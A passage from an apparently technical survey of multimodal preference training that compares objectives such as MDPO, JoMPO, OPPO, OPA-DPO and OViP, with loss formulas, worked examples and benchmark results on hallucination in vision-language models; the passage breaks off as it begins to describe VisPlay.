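The gain on M3CoT, which also supplied training questions, is by far the largest. The gains on the other tests are smaller but consistent, so preference training can improve more than the accuracy of descriptions. The larger model gained more than the smaller one on several tests, unlike in STIC. MPO also raised the average on text-only tests from 62.1 to 63.0, although its data contain no text-only examples.

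When the model reasoned before answering, its MathVista score rose from 56.8 to 64.2 with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers and to 67.0 with MPO, so the rejected answers account for about a quarter of the gain. They mattered more on POPE, where the score with reasoning rose from 82.9 to 84.0 with fine-tuning and to 88.1 with MPO.

Wang and colleagues also compared ways of producing rejected answers on the same model. They kept the questions and chosen answers from the RLAIF-V dataset and replaced the rejected answers.

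| Source of rejected answers for InternVL2-8B | Object HalBench, answers with a false object | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 18.4% | 40.6% |
| POVID | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| STIC | 9.4% | 37.5% |
| SeVa | 9.1% | 39.6% |
| RLAIF-V | 7.3% | 32.3% |
| Continuations without the image | 7.6% | 31.3% |

Continuing an answer without the image worked about as well as checking every claim and used fewer tokens, 571 per pair on M3CoT questions compared with 993. Wang and colleagues suggest that the corrupted images that the other methods use are so unfamiliar to a model that its answers become too poor to be useful. However, the comparison makes all the methods look better than they otherwise would, because RLAIF-V's labeller had already selected the chosen answers. Even training with POVID's rejected answers achieved about 70% of the largest reduction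 in hallucination on Object HalBench.

### Preference training in released models

Later InternVL models kept MPO as a training stage. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models with 1 to 241 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, these models train with MPO on about 200,000 pairs, compared with three million in the original dataset. They then go through online reinforcement learning, in which they write new answers during training.

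Offline training comes first partly because it takes less compute. Developers can reuse one set of sampled answers for several models, whereas online training needs new ones each time. Wang, Gao and colleagues regard offline methods such as MPO as efficient but limited in how far they can improve a model. They report that models already trained with MPO reach better results in the online stage, with fewer steps.

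The 8B model averaged 60.3 on seven reasoning tests, compared with 44.3 for its predecessor, InternVL3-8B. MPO is only one possible cause of the gain, since the new version also went through the online stage and had more reasoning examples in its fine-tuning data. Hallucination remained a weakness. On HallusionBench, which tests for it, the 241B model scored 57.3, while GLM-4.5V, another open model, scored 65.4.

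*AMALIA-VL* (2026) introduces an open model for European Portuguese whose final DPO stage reuses 100,000 samples from InternVL3.5's MPO dataset. The developers added safety examples and preference pairs that they generated from their own fine-tuning data, so that this stage would cover every type of task the model had learned.

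## Why preference training can ignore the image, and how objectives correct this

For *MDPO* (June 2024), Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs from VLFeedback, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, where both versions were given images, the one trained without them did about as well as the other, or even slightly better. It should have learned much less, because the labels in VLFeedback depend partly on faithfulness to the picture.

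Wang and colleagues call this problem unconditional preference, meaning that the model learns to prefer certain answers whatever the picture shows. The experiment shows that the gain did not require images, but it does not show that a model trained with images ignored them. The gain was also small, from 2.11 to 2.28 on a scale of 0 to 6, so there was little improvement for the images to explain.

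### How the loss can fall through wording alone

The DPO loss falls whenever the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. If chosen answers tend to share a certain length, tone or set of phrases, the model can lower the loss by favouring these features without using the image.

Suppose that the log-ratios of +2 and −3 from the earlier DPO example reflect style alone, so that every answer in the preferred style gets +2 and every other answer gets −3, whatever the image. The loss still falls from 0.693 to 0.474, just as it would if the model had learned to check the image.

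*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) separates two kinds of training signal. Comparing answers to the same image teaches a preference based on the whole input, but cannot guarantee that the model interprets the image accurately. When training compares images for the same answer, only the image differs.

### The three terms of MDPO

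MDPO adds an image comparison and an anchor to ordinary DPO. Let $\rho(y \mid m)$ be the log-ratio of answer *y* when the model sees image *m*, and let $m'$ be a cropped copy of the image. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w \mid m) - \beta\rho(y_l \mid m)\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w \mid m) - \beta\rho(y_w \mid m')\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w \mid m) - \delta\big)$$

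The first term is ordinary DPO. The middle term keeps the chosen answer fixed and falls as its log-ratio with the true image rises above its log-ratio with the cropped one. A preference for wording alone does not lower this term. The answer in the example has a log-ratio of +2 with both images, so the two cancel and the term stays at 0.693. If the log-ratio is +2 with the true image and −1 with the cropped one, the term falls to 0.554.

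This term is a sensible training signal, but it does not follow from the Bradley–Terry formula as DPO does. *Z(x)* cancels in DPO only because both answers share the same image and question, whereas this term compares two different images, which have different values of *Z*.

Its labels can also be wrong. If the crop removes only a strip of sky, an answer about a dog is still correct, but the loss pushes down that answer's log-ratio for the cropped image. Wang and colleagues describe the best setting as "randomly cropping less than 20% of the original image", which could mean removing less than a fifth of the picture or keeping less than a fifth.

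### When the chosen answer becomes less probable

The last term of MDPO, the anchor, addresses a problem that DPO also has with text. Because only the difference between the log-ratios counts, −5 for the chosen answer and −10 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −3. But at −5 the chosen answer is about 148 times less probable than under the reference model. (Spread over a sixty-token description, that is a drop of about 8% per token.)

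With $\delta = 0$, the setting in MDPO, the anchor term is 0.598 for a log-ratio of +2 and 0.974 for a log-ratio of −5. It therefore favours the first outcome, but it only penalises a fall in the chosen answer's probability and does not strictly prevent one.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answer's probability. In its experiments with a single prompt and one-token answers, when the chosen and rejected answers were similar, the lost probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The paper adds that displacement is not always harmful. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on both training and test data, and also names similarity between the two answers as an important cause.

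This is a problem for hallucination methods such as POVID and RLHF-V, which deliberately make the two answers nearly identical. However, training on edited answers does not always cause displacement. In BPO, which includes many edited answers, the probabilities of the chosen answers hardly changed.

### What MDPO achieved

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-3B with and without the two new terms. The last column gives the share of Object HalBench answers that mention an object not in the image.

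| Training of Bunny-3B | MMHal-Bench score (higher is better) | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image comparison | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| MDPO (all three terms) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image comparison helped more than the anchor, but the two together did far better than their separate gains would suggest. A model can satisfy the image comparison by making the answer less probable with both images, as long as its probability falls further with the cropped one. The anchor discourages this, which may partly explain why the combination did so well.

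About half of MDPO's advantage over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from the twelve questions with a false premise, such as the one about the rider of a parked motorcycle. The score on these questions was 0.83 before training, 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with MDPO. This is the sort of improvement one would expect from a model that checks a question's premise against the image, but twelve questions is a small sample.

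LLaVA-1.5-7B gained less. Its MMHal-Bench score went from 2.19 to 2.14 with DPO and to 2.39 with MDPO. DPO also raised the share of answers with a hallucination from 57% to 65%, while MDPO lowered it to 54%. On Object HalBench, both methods reduced the share of answers with a false object, from 54.7% to 49.0% with DPO and to 35.7% with MDPO.

Wang and colleagues also asked experts to compare answers on MMHal-Bench from Bunny trained with MDPO and Bunny trained with DPO. The experts judged the MDPO model's answer to be better than or as good as the DPO model's on 89% of the questions.

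Using a random image instead of a crop as the rejected image raised the share of Object HalBench answers with a false object from 27.0% to 40.7%, presumably because a model can reject an unrelated image without using its details. MDPO also improved as the number of pairs grew, whereas DPO did not. But Bunny's descriptions covered fewer of the objects present.

### Text-only shortcuts in reward models

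Separately trained reward models have the same weakness. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, turned InternVL2-8B into a reward model by replacing its word-prediction layer with one that produces a score. They trained one copy on each of three datasets (VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V) and tested each copy on unseen pairs from all three.

A reward model picked the chosen answer an average of 91.4% of the time on pairs from the dataset it had trained on, and 68.1% on pairs from the other two datasets. Li and colleagues then removed the images, either only in testing or in both training and testing.

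| Images available | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training and testing | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| In training only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Never | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

A reward model that never saw the images was thus almost as accurate on familiar data as one that did. This makes the result of the no-image experiment much less surprising, because its preference pairs came from VLFeedback, where a model can predict 85% of the labels from text alone.

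Answer length explains little of the text-only models' accuracy. The chosen answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs, and the models stayed accurate when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths. In POVID, the injected errors often add descriptive details irrelevant to the question, so a model can learn to associate such details with bad answers.

These shortcuts fail on unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues used a text-only reward model to divide each unfamiliar test set into pairs it judged correctly and pairs it got wrong. The ordinary reward model, which had the images, was on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. Some of this gap may exist because those pairs are harder for any model, but its size suggests that the two models relied on much the same cues.

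Their remedy trains a text-only reward model alongside the main one and uses it to weight the pairs. If $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the text-only model's loss on a pair and $\mathcal{L}$ is the main model's loss, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

Suppose the main model gives the correct choice a probability of 70%, which gives a loss of 0.357. The weight is 0.23 if the text-only model gives that choice 90%, and 0.77 if it gives it only 30%. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the text is misleading or uninformative. Developers can discard the text-only model after training.

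Reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar ones from 91.4% to 90.2%. InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 on MM-Vet without answer selection. When a reward model trained on RLHF-V picked the best of 64 answers, the score fell to 39.9 with the ordinary version and rose to 44.5 with the reweighted one.

### Objectives that vary the image

*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists several methods that, like MDPO, keep the answer the same and change the image. The methods differ mainly in which image they reject.

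*RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the crop with a similar photograph from the training set. It hides the parts of a good answer that name objects, attributes or relationships. The model then fills the gaps using the similar photograph, and its version becomes the rejected answer if it differs enough in meaning from the original. The loss combines ordinary DPO with a comparison of the two photographs.

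The gains were small. Re-Align raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the random part of POPE from 88.14 to 88.65, compared with 88.17 for MDPO. Without the image comparison, Re-Align scored 88.18, so the comparison accounts for most of the gain there. But on the adversarial part, Re-Align did slightly better without the image comparison (85.23 against 85.16).

A similar photograph may also support the same answer. In one example, the good answer places a man and his dog on a beach, and most of it would be true of another photograph of a man and a dog on a beach. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) raises this objection for pathology, where models examine enormous tissue scans. Editing such a scan convincingly is impractical, and a similar scan may show the same disease, so the paper pairs each scan with another real one that has the opposite verified finding.

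*Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) applies the same idea to everyday images. Kim and Yoon argue that a model can learn to reject cropped or noisy pictures by recognising the damage, so their method, JoMPO, uses undamaged ones. It has about 5,000 pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically but DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, encodes differently. One pair shows a monarch butterfly on orange flowers, facing right in the first picture and left in the second. GPT-4o writes a question and an answer for each picture.

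Each answer is the chosen one for its own butterfly picture and the rejected one for the other, which removes the advantage of preferring a certain wording. If the model favours the answer "right" by a margin of 0.5 regardless of the picture, the DPO loss is 0.474 for one picture and 0.974 for the other. The total of 1.448 is worse than the 1.386 it would get with no preference.

JoMPO also ranks three conditions for each answer: the matching picture should give the highest reward, no picture the next highest, and the contradicting picture the lowest. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the rewards in that order, the ranking loss is

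$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}} = -\log\left(\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}} \cdot \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}}\right)$$

With equal rewards, all six possible orders are equally likely and the loss is 1.79. Rewards of 0.3, 0 and −0.3 lower it to 1.38.

Kim and Yoon trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same dataset with different objectives. The share of Object HalBench answers that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 55.7% before training to 28.3% with DPO, 26.0% with DPO and cropped images, and 12.3% with JoMPO. Much of the improvement evidently came from the dataset, since ordinary DPO roughly halved the rate.

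Kim and Yoon's own results weaken their case against cropping. When they changed only the rejected image, the MMHal-Bench score was 2.44 with their contrasting photographs, 2.42 with crops and 2.35 with random images, so most of JoMPO's advantage must come from the ranking and the two-way comparison. The training also lowered accuracy on ScienceQA from 68.5% to 63.7%, which they attribute to the benchmark's many questions that depend on knowledge instead of a picture.

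### Objectives that vary the answer or the weight of its words

CHiP (2025) combines the image comparison with preferences over whole answers, segments and single tokens. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) groups it with MDPO as a response to models' tendency to rely mainly on text. The segment and token preferences address a different fault of DPO, which penalises a whole description for one false object.

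Another approach leaves the image unchanged and adds a "blind" rejected answer, which the model wrote without seeing the image. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025) does this and keeps the original rejected answer. *BTS* also gives more weight to the content words in the blind answer that depend most on text, although the increase was small in its training run. Blind answers are good examples of guessing, but the model still compares two answers to the same image. If the blind answers differ in style from the chosen ones, the model can again tell them apart by wording.

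Earlier methods put more weight on words whose probability changes most when the image changes. In *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that this reinforces what the model already detects and neglects what it misses, so they weight words by the model's uncertainty instead.

The UE-DPO method measures the gap with a blurred copy of the image. Suppose the chosen answer mentions ships in the background, but the model's most probable word with the blurred image is "buildings". If the model still scores "buildings" above "ships" with the clear image, the image has not changed its preference, and "ships" counts as uncertain. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, UE-DPO gives such words up to 30% more weight in the chosen answer. In the rejected answer, it reduces the penalty on some words that do depend on the image,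 so that training does not erase correct details.

When trained on the RLHF-V pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 17.4% of its AMBER descriptions with UE-DPO, compared with 22.9% with DPO. With the RLAIF-V pairs, the figures were 12.5% for UE-DPO and 13.4% for DPO, so changing the objective made much less difference when the data was better.

Some details may be too small for the encoder to capture, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an example where the uncertain words refer to people in the distant background. Extra pressure to mention such details could teach the model to guess, which Liu and colleagues suspect is how some hallucinations arise.

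### Training for degraded images

*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to make the model more reliable when image quality is poor. The model writes all the answers itself. For one set of pairs, an attention map identifies the region the model relied on. The model writes the chosen answer with an enlarged crop of that region beside the original image, and the rejected answer with the region erased. An additional loss trains the model to give the chosen answer a higher probability with the crop than with the region erased.

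For the other set of preference pairs, the model generates the rejected answer from a noisy image and the chosen answer from the clear one. The DPO loss compares both answers with the noisy image as input, so the model learns to give the clear-image answer despite the noise.

P2-DPO's aim seems to conflict with that of MDPO, which trains the model to assign an answer a lower probability when the image is degraded. The two aims are compatible if P2-DPO's noise leaves the relevant details visible and MDPO's crop removes them. With heavier noise, P2-DPO could reward confident guessing. The P2-DPO paper shows eight correct answers to questions about heavily degraded images, such as whether there is a fork beside a plate of food. All eight answers are "yes", which is also what a model would guess from context.

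Results on larger tests are more reassuring. On POPE, where half the correct answers are "no", P2-DPO scored more than 4 points above the original LLaVA-1.5-7B on moderately noisy images. On clear images, it reduced the share of AMBER descriptions containing a hallucination from 36.4% to 26.7%, while DPO on human-labelled pairs reduced it to 34.5%. For the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, P2-DPO reduced the share from 29.0% to 24.9%.

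### OPPO: ranking by the strength of visual evidence

*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng et al., 2026) observes that a model often attends to the right part of an image and still answers wrongly. One model misread the number 727 on a bus sign as 720 while attending to it. When the researchers stretched the image to magnify the regions that LLaVA-1.5 attended to, its accuracy on TextVQA rose from 49.3% to 58.1%, and its POPE score from 85.3 to 87.5. Magnification helps only while it is applied, so the researchers built the comparison between original and magnified images into training.

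Their method, OPPO, works as follows:

1. It starts with an image, a question, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The 8,000 examples come from RLAIF-V and TextVQA.
2. The model's attention to the image shows which regions matter for the question. OPPO stretches the image to enlarge them, which gives a stronger view, $m^{+}$.
3. Heavy random noise turns the original image *m* into a weaker view, $m^{-}$.
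4. Training asks the chosen answer to have a higher log-ratio with the stronger view than with the original, and a higher one with the original than with the weaker view.

The loss for the last step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{view}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta_1[\rho(y_w \mid m^{+}) - \rho(y_w \mid m)]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta_2[\rho(y_w \mid m) - \rho(y_w \mid m^{-})]\big)$$

If "727" is the chosen answer, with log-ratios of +3 for the magnified sign, +2 for the original and −1 for the noisy one, and both weights are 0.1, the two parts are 0.644 and 0.554. A model that had only learned to prefer answers of this form might have a log-ratio of +2 for all three views, and both parts would then be 0.693.

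OPPO combines this with ordinary DPO and two other terms. One gives more weight to the span where the two answers differ most, so that a single wrong digit counts for more. The other is supposed to limit how far the model drifts from the reference model at each token, but the printed formula would reward drift on the rejected answer, so a sign may be wrong.

The view comparison contributes the most to OPPO's results. LLaVA-NeXT named a false object in 11.3% of its Object HalBench answers before OPPO training, 4.3% after it, and 9.0% after training without the comparison. OPPO also depends on accurate attention maps. When Zou and colleagues shifted the maps at random, so that OPPO magnified irrelevant regions, the share was 7.5%.

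The table compares the objectives on an old and a newer model. It shows the share of AMBER descriptions that contain a hallucination and the share of Object HalBench answers that mention an object that isn't in the image.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Object HalBench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AMBER | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 54.7% | 21.1% | 40.7% |
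| DPO | 34.5% | 58.1% | 20.5% | 38.5% |
| MDPO | 24.5% | 35.7% | 20.8% | 39.2% |
| CHiP | 19.9% | 25.3% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| OPPO | 14.9% | 28.9% | 19.2% | 35.8% |

On LLaVA-1.5, every method with an image comparison did much better than DPO. On Qwen2.5-VL, the differences almost disappeared, and MDPO did slightly worse than DPO. The LLaVA-1.5 comparison is also less controlled than it looks. Zou and colleagues say that they retested all the methods in the same way, but their MDPO figures exactly match those in the 2024 paper.

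All three objectives made the model worse at extracting information from documents. Its accuracy on KIE-HVQA, which tests this ability, fell from 43.5% to 29.0% with DPO, 27.8% with MDPO and 31.6% with OPPO. Zou and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the test's long instructions, which a small model may follow less well after preference training.

Zou and colleagues did not repeat the no-image control, which trains a copy of the model on the same pairs without pictures. The main comparisons for P2-DPO, JoMPO and UE-DPO also omit it. Zou and colleagues did measure how much training widened the gap in log-probability between accurate and hallucinated answers. With the image, the gap grew by 0.50 under OPPO and 0.44 under DPO. With only the text, it grew by 0.51 under OPPO and 0.53 under DPO.

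The OPPO paper takes the slightly smaller text-only figure as a sign that OPPO relies less on language. But the gap grew as much without the image as with it, even though OPPO is designed to reward visual evidence. The model had apparently still learned to recognise many hallucinated answers by their wording, perhaps because the loss still includes ordinary DPO.

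## Training on the model's own current answers, over several rounds

The objectives in the previous section start from a given set of preference pairs, but the source of the answers in those pairs also matters. In both the RLAIF-V and SIMA experiments, training on the model's own answers worked better than training on answers from outside. On-policy data are answers sampled from the current model. They go out of date as training changes the model, so developers have to keep collecting new ones.

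### Why DPO struggles with unfamiliar answers

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, trace the problem to the KL penalty that DPO shares with RLHF. This penalty becomes very large when the trained model gives substantial probability to an answer that the reference model would almost never write. The exact solution from which DPO is derived has the same effect, because it only rescales the reference model's probabilities and so cannot raise an answer's probability from zero.

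In practice a language model gives every answer some probability, so the difficulty is one of degree. Suppose GPT-4V corrects a 200-token description, and the reference model gives the corrected version a probability of $e^{-200}$. After some training with $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratio is +10 for the correction and −10 for the original. The correction is now about 22,000 times as probable as before, but that is still only $e^{-190}$. The margin has reached 2, which reduces the pair's weight in the update from 0.5 to 0.12, so the pair has little further influence even though the model is still very unlikely to write the correction.

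Yang and colleagues count an answer as on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds a small threshold. This test makes more sense for individual words than for whole answers, because any particular long answer is improbable, even one the model wrote itself.

Their measurements support the general point. On 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily, ordinary DPO hardly changed the average log-probability of the tokens. The KL divergence per token between the trained and original models averaged 0.039 after DPO and 0.371 after their method, OPA-DPO.

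Yang and colleagues object to POVID's injected errors and to the corrections in RLHF-V and HA-DPO because the model would be unlikely to write either. RLAIF-V uses only the model's own answers, but if both answers in a pair contain the same hallucination, ranking them cannot remove it.

### OPA-DPO: fine-tuning on corrections first

OPA-DPO tries to combine outside corrections with familiar answers:

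1. LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 questions about images from the RLAIF-V dataset.
2. GPT-4V checks each answer against the image and the dataset's chosen answer, which serves as a reference. It rates the severity of the hallucination in each sentence and corrects errors with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the reference answers and the corrected answers.
4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which also becomes the new reference model. The reference and corrected answers are the chosen ones, and the model's original answers are the rejected ones.

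The third step resembles what Rafailov and colleagues advise when the chosen answers come from another source. It makes the model more likely to write answers like the corrections, though these are still not strictly on-policy because GPT-4V edited them. The DPO loss also includes an image comparison and an anchor like those in MDPO, with 30% of the pixels masked in the rejected image.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER, objects covered (higher is better) | Object HalBench, answers with a false object |
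|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO (OPA-DPO) | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |
| RLAIF-V | 16.2% | 50.4% | 16.0% |

Fine-tuning alone and DPO alone each lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER by about a third, and together they lowered it by two thirds. The pattern was similar for the 13B model, whose rate was 27.5% after DPO alone and 12.8% after both stages. This fits the argument about unfamiliar answers, but the full procedure also involves more training and uses the same corrections twice, which could explain some of its advantage.

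OPA-DPO used less than a third as many examples as RLAIF-V, but GPT-4V had to examine each one. RLAIF-V did better on MMHal-Bench, scoring 3.00 against OPA-DPO's 2.83. Yang and colleagues describe their OPA-DPO models as slightly conservative because the models avoid uncertain statements and leave out some details. On the adversarial part of POPE, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because it answered "yes" less often.

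The image comparison unexpectedly reduced repetition. Without it, 15.7% of the 7B model's AMBER descriptions got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence, compared with 0.6% for the full method.

### Offline, online and mixed training

OPA-DPO collects the model's answers once, before training. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* compared this kind of offline training with an online version, in which LLaVA-1.6-7B wrote new answers during training and LLaVA-1.6-34B ranked them. A mixed version randomly used either a fixed pair or a new one for each example. The MMHal-Bench judge in this comparison sees the image, and the last column gives the share of COCO objects that the model's descriptions mention. Higher is better in every column.

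| Questions and type of training | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1% |
| POVID, offline | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 40.6 | 73.5% |
| POVID, online | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 43.3 | 68.5% |
| POVID, mixed | 88.0 | 3.10 | 82.8 | 42.8 | 74.5% |
| RLHF-V, offline | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 37.2 | 64.3% |
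| RLHF-V, online | 85.4 | 3.27 | 79.7 | 41.0 | 68.1% |
| RLHF-V, mixed | 85.6 | 3.16 | 78.5 | 41.1 | 67.8% |

With POVID, the fixed pairs reduced hallucination more, presumably because GPT-4V had written their errors for that purpose, while the new answers improved general answer quality more. Mixing the two kept most of both benefits. With RLHF-V, online training matched the human corrections on MMHal-Bench and avoided most of the damage they did on other benchmarks, but it didn't raise the MM-Vet score above its starting point with either set of questions.

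The comparison changes the source of the labels as well as the answers. The fixed preferences came from GPT-4V or people, and the new ones came from the 34B model. The 34B model agreed with the existing labels on 91% to 99% of held-out pairs, depending on the dataset, while the 7B model agreed on 79% to 93%. When the 7B model judged its own answers, training could still improve performance, but less consistently.

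Training on the model's current answers doesn't by itself guarantee a better result. The same project tried PPO and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, RLOO, which both use answers the model writes during training. Neither reliably beat offline DPO, and the researchers suspect the reward models were the cause.

### OViP: building pairs during training

Two answers that a model writes to the same question are often about equally good, which leaves DPO little to learn from. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OViP*, address this by generating many answers and keeping only pairs with a clear difference. They also generate a rejected image for each pair:

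1. The current model writes 16 answers to a question about an image.
2. A language model scores each answer by comparing it with a reference answer.
3. OViP keeps a pair only if the gap between the scores exceeds both a fixed minimum and twice the standard deviation of all 16 scores. The chosen answer must also be good enough and the rejected one bad enough. If all 16 are poor, the reference answer becomes the chosen one.
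4. A language model identifies how the rejected answer differs from the chosen one and describes a picture that would fit the rejected answer. An image generator draws it.
5. The pairs go into a buffer. Once there are enough for a batch, the model trains on them and the process continues with the updated model.

Suppose twelve answers score 8 and four score 2. The standard deviation is about 2.6, so the gap of 6 is more than twice as large and the pair can qualify. If the rejected answer invents a second dog, the generated picture might show two dogs. The loss combines ordinary DPO with an image comparison:

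$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta_1[\rho(y_w \mid m) - \rho(y_w)] + \beta_2[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_w \mid m^-)]\big)$$

Here *m* is the original image, $m^-$ is the generated one, and $\rho(y_w)$ is the log-ratio of the chosen answer without any image. Liu and colleagues set both weights to 0.1, so the terms without an image cancel, and the loss compares the original image with the generated one, much as MDPO compares an original with a crop.

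After one pass through the data, OViP reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench answers that contained a false object from 51.4% to 33.2%. Offline DPO reduced it further, to 26.6%. On AMBER, however, the offline model's descriptions covered 48.9% of the objects present, compared with 50.0% for the original model and 51.1% for OViP. OViP also scored higher than offline DPO on MMHal-Bench (2.52 against 2.35). The offline model's advantage on Object HalBench may come partly from mentioning fewer objects.

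Liu and colleagues combine five hallucination tests into one index of improvement. Online training beat offline training by at least 4 points on this index, with both the DPO loss and the OViP loss. The generated images mattered less. The index was 10.9 with images based on the model's current mistakes, 9.8 with random crops and 9.2 with images generated before training. MDPO's anchor made results worse, although it had helped in OPA-DPO.

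A second pass lowered the share of OViP's Object HalBench answers that contained a false object to 29.5%. Methods without online data got worse on the index in later rounds, especially when they trained on an existing outside dataset.

### What repeated rounds do to the training data

Collecting new answers in every round keeps the data current, as in RLAIF-V, but it doesn't guarantee steady progress. CSR made most of its gains in the first of its three rounds, possibly because a model's successful answers come mainly from questions that are already easy for it.

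Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, studied this with 7,980 mathematics problems from the dataset built for MPO. In each round, Qwen2-VL-7B attempted every problem several times. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on the solutions with the right final answer, then used the fine-tuned model to generate solutions for the next round. This is supervised fine-tuning, without preference pairs.

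If a model solves an easy problem in eight of eight attempts and a hard one in one of eight, the easy problem supplies eight times as many training examples. If the model then fails the hard problem in the next round, that problem disappears from the training set. Guo and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer.

The original problems were spread fairly evenly across five difficulty levels, but 51.1% of the self-generated solutions belonged to the easiest level and almost none to the hardest. Over five rounds, problems that the model always solved made up a growing share of the data, while those it solved in only a quarter of its attempts became rarer.

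The solutions also became shorter. For the hardest problems, their average length fell by 56.5%, to 136 tokens, so by the fifth round the hardest problems had the shortest solutions. Some answers gave little more than the result, and the automatic check accepts these if the result is right.

Making more attempts per problem didn't fix this. After the first round, the model trained with 16 attempts scored 3.89 points higher than the one trained with four, but after the fifth round it scored 0.39 points lower.

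Guo and colleagues tried four ways of rebalancing the data. The next table gives average accuracy after five rounds of training, measured on held-out problems from the same dataset and on two other mathematics tests, MathVerse and We-Math. Each model made 16 attempts per problem.

| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 41.7 |
| All correct solutions | 41.4 | 49.6 |
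| At most four correct solutions per problem | 42.4 | 47.9 |
| Repeating solutions so that every solved problem appears equally often | 42.3 | 51.9 |
| Extra attempts at problems with more failures | 42.0 | 49.1 |
| Extra attempts that start partway through a correct solution | 43.9 | 50.0 |

All four methods helped Qwen2-VL, but two made InternVL2.5 worse. Repeating solutions, the simplest way to give hard problems a larger share of the data, helped both models. It reduced the easiest level's share of Qwen2-VL's data to 24.8% and raised the hardest level's from 1.5% to 6.6%. The largest average gain over plain self-improvement in these results is 2.6 points, less than the 3.86 points reported in the paper's abstract.

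Guo and colleagues also tested whether the model used the pictures when solving hard problems. The original Qwen2-VL did about as well without them. After training with repeated solutions, using eight attempts per problem, it scored 18.8 points higher with the pictures than without. Training had evidently taught it to use visual information.

An excess of easy questions should harm preference training less, because a question that the model always answers correctly provides no rejected answer and so produces no pair. Questions that it always gets wrong also produce no pair, unless the method supplies a good answer, as OViP does with its reference answers.

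### GRPO and self-written questions

Recent self-improvement methods mostly replace DPO with reinforcement learning, and some also have the model write the questions. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of *G* answers to the same question, and each answer receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO then calculates how far each reward lies from the group's average:

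$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive value more probable and answers with a negative value less probable. As in PPO, it limits the size of each update and penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version. Unlike PPO, it uses the group average instead of a separate value model.

Suppose a model answers the question "How many boats are there?" eight times. Five answers receive a reward of 1 and three receive 0. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives values of about +0.77 for the five answers and −1.29 for the three. If all eight had received the same reward, every value would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question.

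### VisPlay: a majority vote as the answer key

VisPlay trains two copies of a vision-language model, a Questioner and a Reasoner. He and colleagues started with about 47,000 web images and discarded the accompanying questions and answers. Each round works as follows:

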